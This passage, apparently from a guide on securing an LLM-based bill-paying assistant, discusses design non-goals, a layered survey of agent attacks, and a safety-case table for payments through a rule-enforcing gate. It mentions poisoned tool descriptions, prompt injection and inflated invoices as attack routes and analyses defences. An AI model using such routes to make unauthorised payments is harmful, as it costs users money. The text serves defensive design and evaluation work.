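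A non-goal should also name the other layer that has to prevent the harm. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) divides agent systems into seven layers and argues that a control at one layer can't detect an attack at another. The gate can still be useful against such attacks, because R1 can stop a payment caused by a poisoned tool description without detecting the poisoning. But Chu's argument is a good reason to check that the other layer's defence exists. Chu sorted 116 papers by layer and by how long an attack takes to unfold, which gives 28 combinations. Seven had no published defence, and three of those had documented attacks, so a designer who writes "another layer handles this" may be referring to a defence that nobody has built. The exact counts are uncertain because one person did the sorting.

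### A safety case for the assistant

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim concerns the whole system, so the gate's guarantee is only one part of the argument. For the assistant, the main claim might be that it is acceptable for this user to let the assistant pay bills from an account that holds at most 1,000 euros.

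| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment by the assistant passes through the gate | A search for spare keys and logins; attempts to reach the bank by other routes | A payment by the assistant on the bank statement that the gate didn't record |
| The gate applies R1, R2 and R3 correctly | Code review; tests at the 500-euro limit and with simultaneous calls | One payment that breaks a rule |
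| The user notices inflated invoices | A trial that mixes false invoices with real ones | The user misses too many of them |
| The user can afford the worst loss | The account balance and the bank's written refusal of overdrafts | The bank allows the account to go below zero |

The third row comes from the list of non-goals. The gate's designer excluded inflated invoices, so the safety case relies on a claim about the user, which needs its own evidence. This row is probably the weakest, because people in Yan's study often approved actions that nobody had requested. If the trial goes badly, the safeguard in the last row still limits the damage.

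This structure fits David C's advice, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, to start from the worst that an attacker with direct access to the tools could do. For the assistant's payments, the worst is losing the whole balance, which is why the last row matters. He also doubts that prompt injection will ever go away entirely, which is a reason not to let a safety case depend on the model resisting every injection.

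The case covers only payments. A similar case for the mailbox would currently fail, because the scope statement lists nobody as responsible for private text emailed to an approved recipient.

### Do non-goals let designers define the problem away?

A critic could object, with some justification, that designers can achieve a perfect score by excluding every attack their gate fails to stop. If a designer sees harmful emails to approved recipients succeed in a test and then declares them out of scope, the attack success rate falls although the gate is no better.

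Testers can prevent this by fixing the non-goals before the test or by reporting excluded attacks separately instead of dropping them. Tiffany and colleagues set a good example by counting false reports as successful attacks, even though Sapien's fixed rules can't detect them. Readers can then decide whether such attacks matter for their own use.

A safety case makes it even harder to hide a problem by listing it as a non-goal, because its main claim is about harm to the user. The gate's designer may exclude the inflated invoice from the gate's claim, but the user can still lose 480 euros, so whoever writes the safety case has to address that loss elsewhere in the argument. But a supplier who sells only the gate has little reason to write one, so the task usually falls to whoever connects the gate to real accounts.
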